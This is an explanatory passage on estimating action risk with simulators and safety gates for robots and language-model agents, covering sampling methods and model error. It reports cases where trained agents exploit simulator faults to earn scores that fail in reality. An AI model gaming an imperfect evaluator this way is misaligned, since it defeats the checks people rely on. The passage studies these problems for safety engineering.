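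Adding workers is the easiest way to finish a set of rollouts sooner, but it does not shorten an individual rollout. Blum and colleagues designed their simulator as a server so that several copies could share the rollouts. Even with a thousand workers, the slow humanoid simulation that Winfield cites would need 40 s for a ten-second rollout. To finish that rollout within half a second, a worker has to run at no less than 20 times real time.

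Shortening the horizon also reduces the computation needed, but the horizon must be long enough for the robot to avoid the dangers it predicts. Blum and colleagues chose about 10 s because their robot covered at most 1 m in that time. They also suggest giving less weight to dangers further in the future, so that longer horizons don't make every action look dangerous. This helps a robot that will simulate again before the danger arrives, but it would be a poor choice for an action that the agent can't interrupt.

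### The risk of waiting

The estimate applies to the state the twin copied, but the real state changes during the calculation. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any second that the forklift driver starts to do something that changes which crossings are safe. The chance that the robot's figures are out of date is then 1% after half a second of computing and about 45% after 30 s. After 30 s, the robot's risk bound of 1 in 10,000 may well apply to a situation that has ended.

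A builder can include the calculation delay in the rollouts. If the calculation takes half a second, each rollout should start with the robot standing still for half a second before it carries out the candidate action. The estimate then applies to the action the robot will really take. However, a longer delay makes it less certain where everyone will be when the robot sets off, so a longer calculation can increase the risk it estimates.

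Standing still may also be dangerous. Suppose the robot has stopped halfway across the bay, in the forklift's path, and its chance of being hit there is 0.2% per second. Computing for half a second adds a risk of about 0.1%, while computing for 30 s adds about 6%. Most of the benefit of simulation comes early: going from 0.1 to 0.5 s lowers the bound by 2.4 percentage points, while going from 3 to 30 s lowers it by only 0.09 points. Adding the bound to the risk of waiting gives a crude total, which is lowest after about 1.2 s, at roughly 0.5%. At the edge of the bay, where waiting adds almost no risk, the robot could reasonably compute for much longer. It should therefore do its slow calculations before it sets off and leave only quick checks for the crossing.

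### Screening candidates first

Dividing the runs equally wastes many of them on obviously bad crossings. With 5,000 runs, the robot could instead give each of the ten candidates 50 runs, keep the best three, and give each of those 1,500 more. If none of a crossing's 1,500 runs ends in harm, the upper bound on its risk is 0.2%, compared with 0.6% under equal division.

The first round is unreliable. A crossing with a true risk of 1% has a 61% chance of getting through 50 runs without harm, so this round removes only the clearly dangerous candidates. It can also remove a good one, since a crossing with a risk of 0.1% has a 5% chance of at least one harmful run in 50. Losing a good candidate usually just leaves the robot with a somewhat less convenient crossing. Because a dangerous candidate can survive the first round, the finalists need many more runs. Their final risk estimates should use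 only the new runs, since candidates chosen for doing well in the first round will tend to look safer than they are if those runs are counted again.

Some screening needs no rollouts. In the corridor experiment, the consequence engine roughly halved its computing by ignoring everything outside a limited area of attention. This mattered little because the robots were so slow, but a forklift at 3 m/s covers 30 m during a ten-second rollout. An area large enough to include it in time would probably cover the whole bay and save no computing.

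### Making rare harms common

Importance sampling changes the simulation so that harm happens more often and then corrects for the change. The twin draws its runs from an altered set of probabilities, called the proposal. It gives each harmful run a weight:

weight = probability of the run under the original model / probability under the proposal

The estimated risk is the sum of the weights of the harmful runs, divided by the number of all runs.

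Suppose the forklift driver reverses without looking in 1 of 1,000 crossings and hits the robot in 20% of those cases. The true risk is 0.02%, and 500 ordinary runs have a 90% chance of showing no collision. Importance sampling could make the simulated driver reverse without looking in half of the runs. About 250 runs would then contain a reversal, and about 50 of those would end in a collision. Each collision gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 500 = 0.02%, which matches the true risk. Its relative error is about 13%. Ordinary sampling would need about 278,000 runs to match that, or about 555 times as many.

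*Safe Start* (2026) explains that for some well-understood problems, such methods reduce the number of samples needed from an amount proportional to 1/p to one that grows only with log(1/p). In these cases, the advantage grows as the event becomes rarer.

Developers of self-driving cars have a strong reason to use the method, because crashes are so rare that measuring their frequency would take billions of miles of driving. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a driving test in simulated traffic where dangerous encounters are more frequent than on real roads. Weighting the results to correct for this gives an unbiased estimate of the crash rate in simulated ordinary traffic. Because the test is run before deployment, it can take much longer than a check before a single action.

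Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, apply importance sampling to language models. An agent built on such a model may act differently each time it receives the same instructions, and they want to estimate how often it would do something disastrous. They adjust the model's weights to make the rare output more common, sample from the adjusted model as the proposal, and correct for the difference between it and the original. While adjusting the weights, they monitor how uneven the corrections are and restrain the changes when a few runs start to dominate.

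For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the computing for both training and sampling. This result is for the events that were easiest to verify, which concerned whether particular pieces of text appeared in the output. The models were also small by current standards, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. The estimates were rough. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, averaged over the events rarer than 1 in 10 million. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a thousand, but not to decide whether a risk is just above or just below a limit.

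The gain is smaller for more frequent harms. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier method by Angell and others that needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for harmful outputs with probabilities around 1 in 10,000. The training would also be hard to fit into a gate's deadline. The method estimates a probability for one fixed input, but each action presents a new situation, so a gate would have to train a new proposal each time or reuse one from a similar situation.

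Long runs are also difficult because the weights at each step multiply. If the proposal makes each of 100 steps 10% more likely than the original model does, the whole run becomes nearly 14,000 times as likely. Small differences at each step can therefore leave the estimate dependent on a few runs with very large weights.

### Harms the proposal leaves out

The main danger of importance sampling is that the proposal may make one kind of harm common and leave another rare. Suppose that, besides the reversing forklift, there is a worker behind the lorry who steps into the robot's path and is hit in 0.02% of crossings, which brings the true risk to 0.04%. The builder did not think of the worker, so the proposal only makes the driver reverse more often. In about 95% of batches of 500 runs, the robot never hits the worker in a run with an ordinary driver, and the estimate stays close to 0.02%,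 half the true value. In nearly all the other batches, one such collision appears with a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate by 0.4 percentage points, to about ten times the true risk.

The estimates are correct on average over many batches, but the robot has only one. The usual standard error doesn't reflect the missing harm, because it is calculated from the same runs in which that harm did not appear. Plain sampling would also miss the worker in most batches, but the rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.6%, which is still above the true risk. With importance sampling, the robot has 50 simulated collisions and a small standard error, which make the wrong estimate look much more reliable.

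*Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) uses a learned transformation of the simulation's random inputs that makes different kinds of failure easier to find. In tests that included simulated car racing and a system that prevents aircraft from hitting the ground, the method covered the failures better than sampling without the transformation. No such method is guaranteed to find every kind of failure. A practical precaution is to use some of the runs, perhaps a fifth, for ordinary sampling and to investigate any harm that appears there but not under the proposal distribution.

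The builder should also not assume that accidents need unusual circumstances. Liu and colleagues cite research in which more than 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A proposal that mostly samples reckless forklift drivers could miss most of the accidents in a loading bay.

Splitting is a related method that doesn't change the probabilities of events. The twin runs ordinary rollouts until some of them get close to harm, copies those, and continues the copies with new random events. Suppose 10% of runs bring the forklift within 3 m of the robot, 10% of those bring it within 1 m, and 10% of those end in a collision. The collision risk is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, and a few hundred runs at each stage can estimate it. The method needs a measure of closeness to harm, such as distance. A software agent that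 may delete a database often has no such measure, because the database is intact until the command runs.

### Faster simulators

A surrogate model reduces the computing time of each run rather than the number of runs. *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (2026) gives the slow convergence of Monte Carlo estimation as the main reason for building one. Developers train the surrogate in advance on runs of the slow simulator. Learned models can be very fast; DreamGuard, for example, takes 25 ms per check.

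A surrogate learns little about rare harms from ordinary training runs. If the risk of a collision is 0.02%, 10,000 runs of the slow simulator contain only about two. Training the surrogate to predict a quantity that every run provides, such as the smallest gap between the robot and the forklift, works better, with a gap of zero counted as a collision. All 10,000 runs then become useful examples. But if the predicted gap can be wrong by 5 cm, the surrogate can't be used to determine whether a run with a smaller predicted gap ends in a collision.

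The twin can rerun these doubtful runs on the slower simulator. Combining a coarse model with a more accurate one in this way is called multi-fidelity simulation. Suppose the loading bay's 10 ms rollouts come from a coarse model, and a more accurate model takes 250 ms per rollout. Running all 5,000 rollouts on the accurate model would take the 100 workers 12.5 s. Running them on the coarse model takes 0.5 s, and if 100 of them end with a doubtful gap, rerunning those on the accurate model takes another 0.25 s. The total is 0.75 s, which is about 17 times faster than using the accurate model for every rollout.

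This saving requires trusting the coarse model whenever it predicts a comfortable gap. If it assumes a dry floor, it may predict a gap of 40 cm in a run that really ends in a collision, and nobody will check that run. The builder can estimate how often this happens by repeating a random sample of comfortable runs on the accurate model. By the rule of three, if 300 repeated runs reveal no collision, the share of comfortable runs that are really collisions could still be as high as 1%. In that case, even 50,000 coarse runs can't support a bound of 0.1% for the accurate model.

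*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a similar choice between two ways to simulate a self-driving car. Model-in-the-loop simulation replaces the car's software with a simplified model, while software-in-the-loop simulation runs the software itself. Running the software is so much slower that millions of samples take a long time even on a computing cluster, so the framework recommends combining it with importance sampling or splitting. The simplified model lacks the real software's faults, so if the robot's braking code sometimes ignores a sensor reading, only a simulation that runs that code can expose the fault.

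The framework also uses discrete-event simulation, which skips from one important event, such as a component failure, to the next without computing the moments in between. This could help the robot estimate the chance of a brake failure during a whole shift, but it would help little with a ten-second crossing in which everyone is constantly moving.

### Computing the answer in advance

The most impressive speed-up comes from a twin that does nearly all its work before the emergency. *Real-time Bayesian inference at extreme scale* (Henneking, Camier and colleagues, 2025) describes a tsunami warning system for the Cascadia subduction zone, an earthquake fault off the west coast of North America. Destructive waves can reach the shore in under ten minutes, and the researchers allow less than a minute for computing a warning. In that time, the twin has to use pressure-sensor readings to work out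 how the seafloor moved, then forecast wave heights, with a measure of uncertainty for each.

Working out the movement requires estimating a billion unknown numbers. The researchers calculate that standard methods would take 50 years on 512 graphics processors. Their twin solves the same equations exactly in 0.2 s on a modest system, which they describe as a ten-billion-fold speed-up.

This is possible because, in the equations, the effects of separate seafloor movements add up, and delaying a movement delays its effects without changing them. The researchers can therefore run one large wave calculation for each sensor in advance, store the results, and combine them when readings arrive. The 0.2 s does not include these advance calculations, which ran on up to 43,520 graphics processors of the supercomputer El Capitan. The researchers could not use a surrogate, because each training example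 would have taken about an hour on 512 graphics processors, and the problem has no simpler structure for a surrogate to learn.

A loading bay does not have these properties. Two movements that are harmless separately can together cause a collision, for example when the forklift reverses as the robot turns towards it. The builder would have to store a risk for every possible arrangement. Describing one takes at least ten numbers: two for the robot's position, four for the forklift's position, speed and heading, and four for the positions of the two people. With only ten values for each number, there are ten billion arrangements. Simulating ten candidates 500 times in each would take the 100 workers nearly 160 years. A new pallet on the floor would then make part of the table wrong.

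The robot can still precompute and store parts of the answer, which works best for parts that do not depend on how the pallets are arranged that day. For example, a table of stopping distances for each speed and floor condition is small, remains valid when the pallets move, and saves the twin from computing the same braking curves thousands of times.

### Choosing when to simulate

An agent can also save time by simulating only the actions that change something. Suppose a software agent takes 200 actions, of which 180 only read files or pages. If each check takes 10 s, checking every action adds more than half an hour, while checking only the other 20 adds a little over three minutes. Skipping the reads also removes most of the text that a language-model gate would have to process.

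An agent can reasonably use reversibility to decide which actions to check, because a mistake it can undo does less harm if discovered afterwards. But the agent has to judge reversibility before it has simulated anything, and it may not be able to tell much about a command's effects from its name. Correcting a customer's name, for example, seems reversible, but it may trigger an email that can't be taken back. If the agent wrongly classifies an action as reversible, it skips the simulation that could have revealed the error. It should therefore use the twin to check any action it can't classify with confidence.

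Familiarity with an action can provide better evidence than simulation. If the robot has driven slowly along the wall 10,000 times without harm, the rule of three bounds the risk at 0.03%. This is 20 times lower than the bound the robot can get from half a second of rollouts, and it contains no simulator error because it comes from the real bay. The robot could reasonably cross without simulating, as long as today's conditions resemble those of the earlier crossings. The record does not apply if the floor was dry for all 10,000 crossings and is wet today.

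The robot therefore needs some signal that conditions have changed. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* studies a robot that reassesses its chances of success when certain events occur. In simulated tests, the robot followed a fixed route through a 4 m by 10 m space, part of which halved its intended speed and made its movements erratic. The researchers varied how well the robot's world model represented such disturbances. For the loading-bay robot, a similar signal could be a wheel that slips more than the twin predicted, or a driver it has not seen before. Either should prompt new rollouts of even the most familiar crossing, but only after the builder or the robot has updated the twin's floor and driver, because the rollouts would otherwise use the old assumptions.

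## Why the chosen action can be riskier than its simulation suggests

Suppose the straight crossing has a 2% risk of collision on today's wet floor, but the twin still models the floor as dry, so only 0.5% of rollouts end in a collision. In 200 rollouts, the robot would typically see one collision, giving a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01% to 2.8%, which includes the true risk. In 20,000 rollouts, it would see about 100 collisions, and the interval would shrink to between 0.4% and 0.6%, making the robot much more confident in an estimate that is still too low.

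The extra rollouts shrink only the sampling error and leave the model discrepancy, which here comes from the dry floor. If b is the error due to discrepancy and s is the standard error, the typical size of the total error is

√(b² + s²)

In this case the simulator's bias, b, is 1.5 percentage points. The extra rollouts cut the sampling error, s, from 0.5 points to 0.05, but the total root-mean-square error only falls from 1.58 points to 1.50. A confidence interval reflects only s, so it becomes ten times narrower even though the total error barely changes.

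Real crossings could expose the discrepancy, but not if the builder pools them with the simulated ones. Fifty real crossings with one collision and 5,000 rollouts with 25 collisions give a pooled risk of 0.51%, almost the same as the simulator's 0.5%. According to *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026), mixing the two kinds of data like this fails when the simulator is severely biased. The paper's proposed method uses simulated data to reduce the random noise in learning from real experience, and it matched or beat training on real data alone, even with a badly biased simulator.

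The twin may overstate some risks and understate others, and these errors may well cancel out on average over all the candidate actions. But the robot picks the action that looks safest, which can favor actions whose risks the twin understates.

### Picking the lowest estimate

Imagine that all ten crossings carry exactly a 2% risk. The twin's estimates are each out by about a factor of two, independently of one another and as often too high as too low. (More precisely, the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 on a base-2 logarithmic scale, so about two thirds of the estimates lie between 1% and 4%.) The lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the middle, so the lowest estimate is typically

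2% × 2^(−1.54) ≈ 0.7%

This is a geometric mean, which suits errors that multiply. No crossing is safer than the others, so the robot has chosen the one whose risk the twin underestimates most.

Suppose the robot gains 1 unit for each crossing, loses 100 if it has an accident and gains nothing by waiting. Crossing is worthwhile if the risk is below 1%. At an estimated risk of 0.7%, the robot expects to gain 0.3 units. But the true risk is 2%, so it loses an average of 1 unit per crossing. The next table shows how often the robot makes this mistake with different numbers of candidates, all with a true risk of 2%.

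| Candidates | Typical lowest estimate | Chance that the lowest estimate is below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 16% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 40% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 82% |
| 30 | 0.5% | 99% |

Considering more candidates therefore makes a wrong approval more likely, and so does letting the agent try again after a rejection. If the robot may replace ten rejected crossings with ten new ones, its chance of finding an estimate below 1% rises from 82% to 97%. Capping the number of attempts, as SafePred does, limits this effect but does not remove it.

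Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, three options each have a true value of zero, and the estimates are unbiased with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks it should expect a result 0.85 worse than estimated. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the choice may still be sound. If the robot had to cross, picking the lowest estimate would be as good a way as any to choose among ten equal crossings. The mistake is to treat that estimate as the actual risk and compare it with the limit. Contractors face a similar problem called the winner's curse, in which the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost of the job.

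The robot can remove part of the effect by simulating the chosen crossing again and using only the new rollouts. This deals with the part that comes from sampling error. It does nothing about the part that comes from model discrepancy, because if the twin underestimates this crossing, the new rollouts will underestimate it too. (Another remedy, which Smith and Winkler use, is to adjust the estimates with Bayesian statistics before acting on them.)

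The curse weakens when the true risks differ, because a crossing that is much safer than the others will usually have the lowest estimated risk too. If one crossing has a risk of 0.1% and the other nine have 2%, the robot picks the safe one about 99% of the time, and its estimate is hardly biased. But the effect fades more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) explains that an error in their simulation model had made the figures too small. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22. At two standard deviations it is 0.21, and at three it is 0.07.

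An agent that picks the action with the lowest estimated risk also favours the actions that its twin predicts least accurately. Suppose the estimates for nine familiar crossings are out by a factor of only about 1.2, while the estimate for the tenth, behind the forklift, is out by a factor of four. All ten still have a true risk of 2%. The tenth will have the lowest estimate in about 43% of decisions, and when it does, that estimate will typically be about 0.6%.

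Shared errors make selection less misleading. If simulating a dry floor halves all ten estimates, choosing the lowest does not add to the underestimate, because the error is the same for every crossing. When half of the variance in the errors is common to all ten crossings, the lowest estimate rises from 0.7% to about 0.9%. When all of it is common, the lowest estimate is typically 2%, as with a single candidate. A builder can make sampling errors partly shared by testing every crossing against the same set of simulated forklift movements. But a shared discrepancy such as the dry floor does not average out over a day's crossings, so the robot will keep underestimating every risk until someone corrects the simulated floor.

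### How small errors add up over a crossing

A rollout is a sequence of predictions, each of which starts from the previous one. Small errors can accumulate along the way, so the rollout may be inaccurate even if each prediction is very accurate.

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Suppose that from any state, and for any action, the twin's distribution for the next state is within e of the real one. With e = 0.001, no event in the next step has a probability that is wrong by more than 0.1 percentage points. A bound on the error over H steps follows from a short argument:

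1. Start a real crossing and a simulated one from the same state.
2. Two distributions within e of each other have at least 1 − e of their probability in common. It is therefore possible to pair the random events in the two crossings so that both reach the same next state with a probability of at least 1 − e.
3. While the two crossings remain identical, the same reasoning applies to the next step. The chance that they separate somewhere in H steps is at most e + e + … + e, or He.
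4. If they never separate, either both contain a collision or neither does. The two probabilities of a collision therefore differ by no more than the chance of separation.

The result is

|simulated risk − real risk| ≤ He

If the twin advances in steps of 0.1 s, a ten-second crossing has 100 steps, and the bound is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. A crossing with an estimated risk of 0.5% could have a real risk of up to 10.5%.

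This is a version of the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) point out that the usual proof counts some errors more than once, since two crossings that have already separated cannot separate again. They instead track the overlap, of which at least a fraction 1 − e remains after each step, so the error is at most 1 − (1 − e)^H. For the crossing, this lowers the bound only slightly, from 10 points to 9.5. Over 2,000 steps it gives 86%, while the simple formula gives a meaningless 200%.

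The general form of the lemma covers scores that accumulate at every step. Errors can then grow with the square of the horizon, because an early mistake affects all later scores. With the same e and H, the expected number of steps the robot spends too close to a person could be wrong by almost 5 out of 100.

Lobel and Parr prove that their bound is tight by constructing a case that reaches it. In a loading-bay version, the forklift driver never reverses in the twin, but in reality he reverses with a probability of 0.001 in each step and hits the robot every time he does. All the errors then point in the same direction, and each leads to harm that nothing later can undo. In real crossings the error is usually smaller. If only one reversal in five ended in a collision, it would be about 2 percentage points. If reversals were also dangerous only during the 20 steps when the robot is behind the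 forklift, it would be about 0.4 points. Some errors also cancel out, as when the twin makes the driver slightly too fast in one step and slightly too slow in the next.

The bound is also hard to use as a guarantee. To be sure of the risk to within 0.1 points over 100 steps, the builder would need e to be at most 0.00001 in every state a rollout might reach, not just on average over recorded states. Total variation can also be large when the error is trivial. If the twin predicts one exact position for the forklift, and the real forklift is certain to be a millimetre away, the distance is 1, the maximum, although a millimetre hardly matters to the robot. The bound does show that accuracy over one step is a poor guide to accuracy over a hundred. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that, because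 better mathematics cannot tighten the bound much, improvement has to come from how developers train the simulator.

An agent can limit the build-up of prediction errors by observing the real state and planning again. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested an agent that used a learned model to plan 30 steps ahead in episodes of up to 100 steps. The agent reached its target in 36% of episodes when it saw only the first state and then planned from its own predictions, and in 52% when it observed the real outcome and replanned after every step. Shortening the rollouts to five steps lowered success to 23% without feedback and 30% with it. The shorter rollouts had less time to go wrong, but they ended too far from the target to show which plan was best. The loading-bay robot could also replan during the crossing, but this helps only while it can still stop or turn back, not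 after it has dropped a crate off the ramp.

### Optimisers that find the simulator's faults

A robot choosing among ten fixed crossings benefits from the twin's faults only by luck, but an optimiser that can try any path and speed may find them systematically. The crude twin, for example, models the forklift as a plain box without forks. This makes no difference if none of the ten crossings passes close in front of the forklift. But an optimiser looking for the quickest harmless path would soon drive the simulated robot through the space where the forks should be, because that path is short and nothing there ever hits the robot. *RENEW* (2026) describes this as model exploitation, where a policy finds transitions that the model gets wrong and uses them to earn high scores that it cannot repeat in the real environment.

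Kadian and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, found that agents trained in a popular indoor navigation simulator learned to exploit the way it handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it instead of stopping, which made the simulator smoother for people to control. The agents used the sliding to take shortcuts that appeared to go through walls. They failed badly on a real robot, whose bump sensors force it to stop on contact. Across nine navigation models, success in simulation had a correlation of only 0.18 with success on the robot, and the correlation improved when the researchers switched off the sliding. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) reports that at least one published method was still training its agents with sliding on, because that was the simulator's default setting.

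Learned simulators have more faults for an agent to exploit. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained agents inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom. In one version, agents got a perfect score of 2,100 most of the time but did worse than random play in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes another of their results, in which an agent learned to extinguish incoming fireballs, which is impossible in the real game.

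*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) measured the gap on a simulated four-legged robot, the ANYmal D. Singh rebuilt a published neural network that predicts the robot's movements 50 times a second, trained new versions of it on a short recording of the robot walking, and trained walking policies inside those versions. Singh then tested the policies in a separate, hand-built physics simulator, which was checked by confirming that the original developers' policy could walk in it.

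| Learned simulator used for training | Score inside that simulator | Test episodes that ended in a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Published version | 2.07 | 10% |
| Rebuilt version 1 | 5.13 | 100% |
| Rebuilt version 2 | 3.95 | 100% |
| Rebuilt version 3 | 3.79 | 100% |

The policies that scored best in training were the ones that could not walk. Their states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as those of the developers' policy. For the policy trained in the published version, the figure was 1.9 times.

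The scores are not strictly comparable, because the published version subtracts a penalty when its predictions are uncertain and the three rebuilt ones did not. But the penalty alone did not solve the problem, because in a rebuilt version that had it, one policy stood still and another fell in every test. In a later version, trained on far more data, the policy learned to end each imagined episode after one step, because the penalty outweighed any reward for walking. The study has one author and tested one type of robot, only in simulation, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems.

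Two other studies report the same pattern for robot arms whose simulators generate video. In *PlayWorld* (2026), training for too long in the simulator brought apparent gains while real-world success fell. *WoVR+* (2026) describes imagined successes that fail on the real robot, and notes that training on them rewards a policy for exploiting the simulator's errors. However, *PlayWorld* also found that training on some imagined failures did little harm, probably because those situations never occur in reality.

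The loading-bay robot does not train while choosing a crossing, but its developers may have trained its policy in the simulator that the gate now uses. The policy would then propose crossings that exploit the missing forks, and the gate would approve them because it has the same fault. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) calls this inflation of the score the simulation optimisation bias. Its method varies the simulator's physics during training and uses an estimate of the bias to decide when to stop.

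### Hazards missing from the twin

A twin that can't simulate a hazard gives it a probability of zero. If pallets stacked by a wall can topple but the twin models them as fixed in place, none of its rollouts will include a falling pallet.

Choosing the crossing with the lowest estimated risk makes this worse. Suppose again that every crossing has a 2% risk. The twin can simulate everything that might go wrong on nine of them, but it omits the pallets, which account for 1.9 of the 2 percentage points on the slow crossing along the wall. Even if the twin is otherwise perfect, it estimates the risk of this crossing at 0.1% and the others at 2%, so the robot chooses the wall crossing every time. Unlike random errors, which would favour different crossings on different occasions, the omission favours the same one until somebody notices it or a falling pallet reveals it.

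Simulators that learn from data tend to omit whatever the data lack. The recording in Singh's study had 10,000 rows and no falls. The rebuilt simulators produced a fall in at most 0.2% of episodes, while the same policies fell in all 80 of their tests. Even when Singh supplied the true movements leading up to a fall, the simulators predicted it within 0.2 s in no more than 12% of cases. The same could happen to a twin that learns from 10,000 safe crossings of the loading bay, because its data would contain no accidents.

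The builder can add failures deliberately, for instance by staging near misses with a dummy in place of a worker. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) does this with robot arms. Video-based simulators had trouble with failures caused by small errors, such as a slightly misplaced grip. The researchers collected examples in which a robot nearly succeeded and trained the simulator to predict success or failure along with the images, which improved the simulator substantially. This works for failures that the builder can think of and that are practical to stage.

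Omissions are harder to catch when the same model chooses the action and predicts its result. A language-model agent that lacks information about the old backup script may propose the Python upgrade, and a gate that uses the same model probably lacks it too. Suppose an agent proposes a harmful command in 10% of tasks, and its gate misses 10% of harmful commands in testing. If the two fail independently, a harmful command gets past the gate in 1% of tasks. But if half of the harmful proposals result from information that both lack, the gate misses all of those and 10% of the rest, so a harmful command gets past it in 5.5% of tasks.

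*Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) gives examples of this. In one, a model describes its chosen plan as successful, and the plan then fails. In a game of Pac-Man, a ghost catches the player at the 17th action, although the model had predicted seven further states. These are individual episodes, so they don't show how often such failures occur.

A model's own uncertainty estimate may not reveal the problem. The published simulator in Singh's study makes five predictions at once and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. The disagreement ranked forecasts by error well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps, but it greatly understated the size of the errors. Only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with the 68% expected from a calibrated estimate. One likely reason is that the five predictions share all but the last stage of one network,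 so they can all be wrong in the same way. A second model trained on different data, or a sensor with a different view, would provide better evidence.

### When an imperfect twin still ranks actions correctly

One could object that the robot can choose the safest crossing without knowing the exact risks, as long as the twin ranks the crossings correctly, which even a flawed twin may do. For example, if the twin's dry floor halves every risk estimate, the order stays the same.

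A twin can still usually rank actions correctly when the true differences between their risks are larger than the differences between its errors. Suppose its risk estimates for two crossings are each typically out by a factor of two, independently. If one crossing is twice as dangerous as the other, the twin ranks them correctly 76% of the time. This rises to 92% if it is four times as dangerous, and 99.8% if it is 16 times as dangerous. The twin should therefore be much more reliable at rejecting reckless crossings than at choosing between two reasonable ones.

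*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies the same question for whole policies. It defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality. If developers can vary a policy continuously, the paper proves, a useful model either agrees with reality about every comparison or gets at least one pair the wrong way round. This remains true even among policies that are close to the best. The reversed pair may differ only trivially, however, so the paper also derives a "safe horizon" within which large reversals are impossible. A simplified version of the condition is

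horizon < √(ε / e)

where e is the largest error in any one step, in total variation, and ε is the size of reversal that the builder wants to exclude, when each step earns a score between 0 and 1. With e = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, the safe horizon is about 10 steps, or one second of the crossing. Beyond that the ranking may still be correct, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

Experiments suggest that a simulator ranks options more accurately when it closely copies the real conditions. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared robots' results in simulation and on hardware. The correlation was −0.475 for a general benchmark, so systems that did better in simulation tended to do worse in reality. It rose to 0.895 for simulations built to match the real experiments. The study ranked whole vision systems rather than candidate actions from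 one state, but a generic warehouse simulator could mislead the robot in the same way.

Greater accuracy over a few steps is not enough to improve a ranking. Singh made 18 modified copies of the published simulator by training it briefly on data from the physics model used for the tests. All 18 predicted that physics better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, yet policies trained in 13 of them failed to walk. Running a policy already known to walk in each simulator, and scoring its performance there, ranked the simulators much better. The rank correlation between this score and how well the newly trained policies walked in the final test was 0.79. The score may partly measure how far each copy had moved from the original, and the check requires a trusted policy. For the loading bay, the equivalent would be to run a crossing in the twin that the robot has made safely thousands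 of times, and reject the twin if the simulated robot has trouble with it.

A gate can let through a crossing that is too risky even if the twin ranks every crossing correctly. If the twin halves every risk, the safest crossing may have a true risk of 1.6% but an estimated risk of 0.8%, which passes a limit of 1%. The ranking would be enough if the robot had to cross immediately and every crossing were worth the same. But the robot can also wait, so it has to weigh a gain of 1 unit against a possible loss of 100, and that decision depends on the size of the risk.

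## How agents use the forecasts they are given

Suppose the loading-bay robot had a perfect twin, with a floor as wet as the real one and a simulated driver who reverses as often as the real driver. A robot programmed to take the crossing with the fewest simulated collisions would choose well. But if a language model steers the robot and calls the twin as a tool, the model has to decide when to run a simulation, which crossings to try and what the results mean. It may misread the results or never run a simulation at all.

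In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents a simulator that made no errors, so its fidelity could not explain any failure. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared agents without forecasts, agents that could ask for them, and agents that had to pass a gate.

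### An exact simulator as an optional tool

Qian and colleagues tested nine vision-language models, which read images as well as text. Each model played two puzzle games (crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, and pushing boxes onto targets), looked for objects in simulated rooms, and moved blocks with a simulated robot arm. The models could call a simulator, which copied the environment in its current state, ran the proposed moves in the copy, and returned up to three images of what happened.

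The models worked in three modes. In the first, they had no simulator and were not told that one existed. In the second, they could either simulate or act at each turn. In the third, they were instructed to simulate before every action. The table gives the share of episodes in which each model completed its task, and how often it used the simulator when it was optional.

| Model | No simulator | Optional simulator | Required simulator | Episodes with a simulation, when optional |
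|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 4% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 30% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 16% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 38% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 23% | over 99% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 27% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 24% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 24% | 22% |

Six of the nine models did worse when they could choose to simulate, and all nine did worse when they had to. The paper's abstract reports losses of up to 5%, but Llama-4-Maverick lost 8 points with the optional simulator and GPT-5-mini lost 25 points with the required one.

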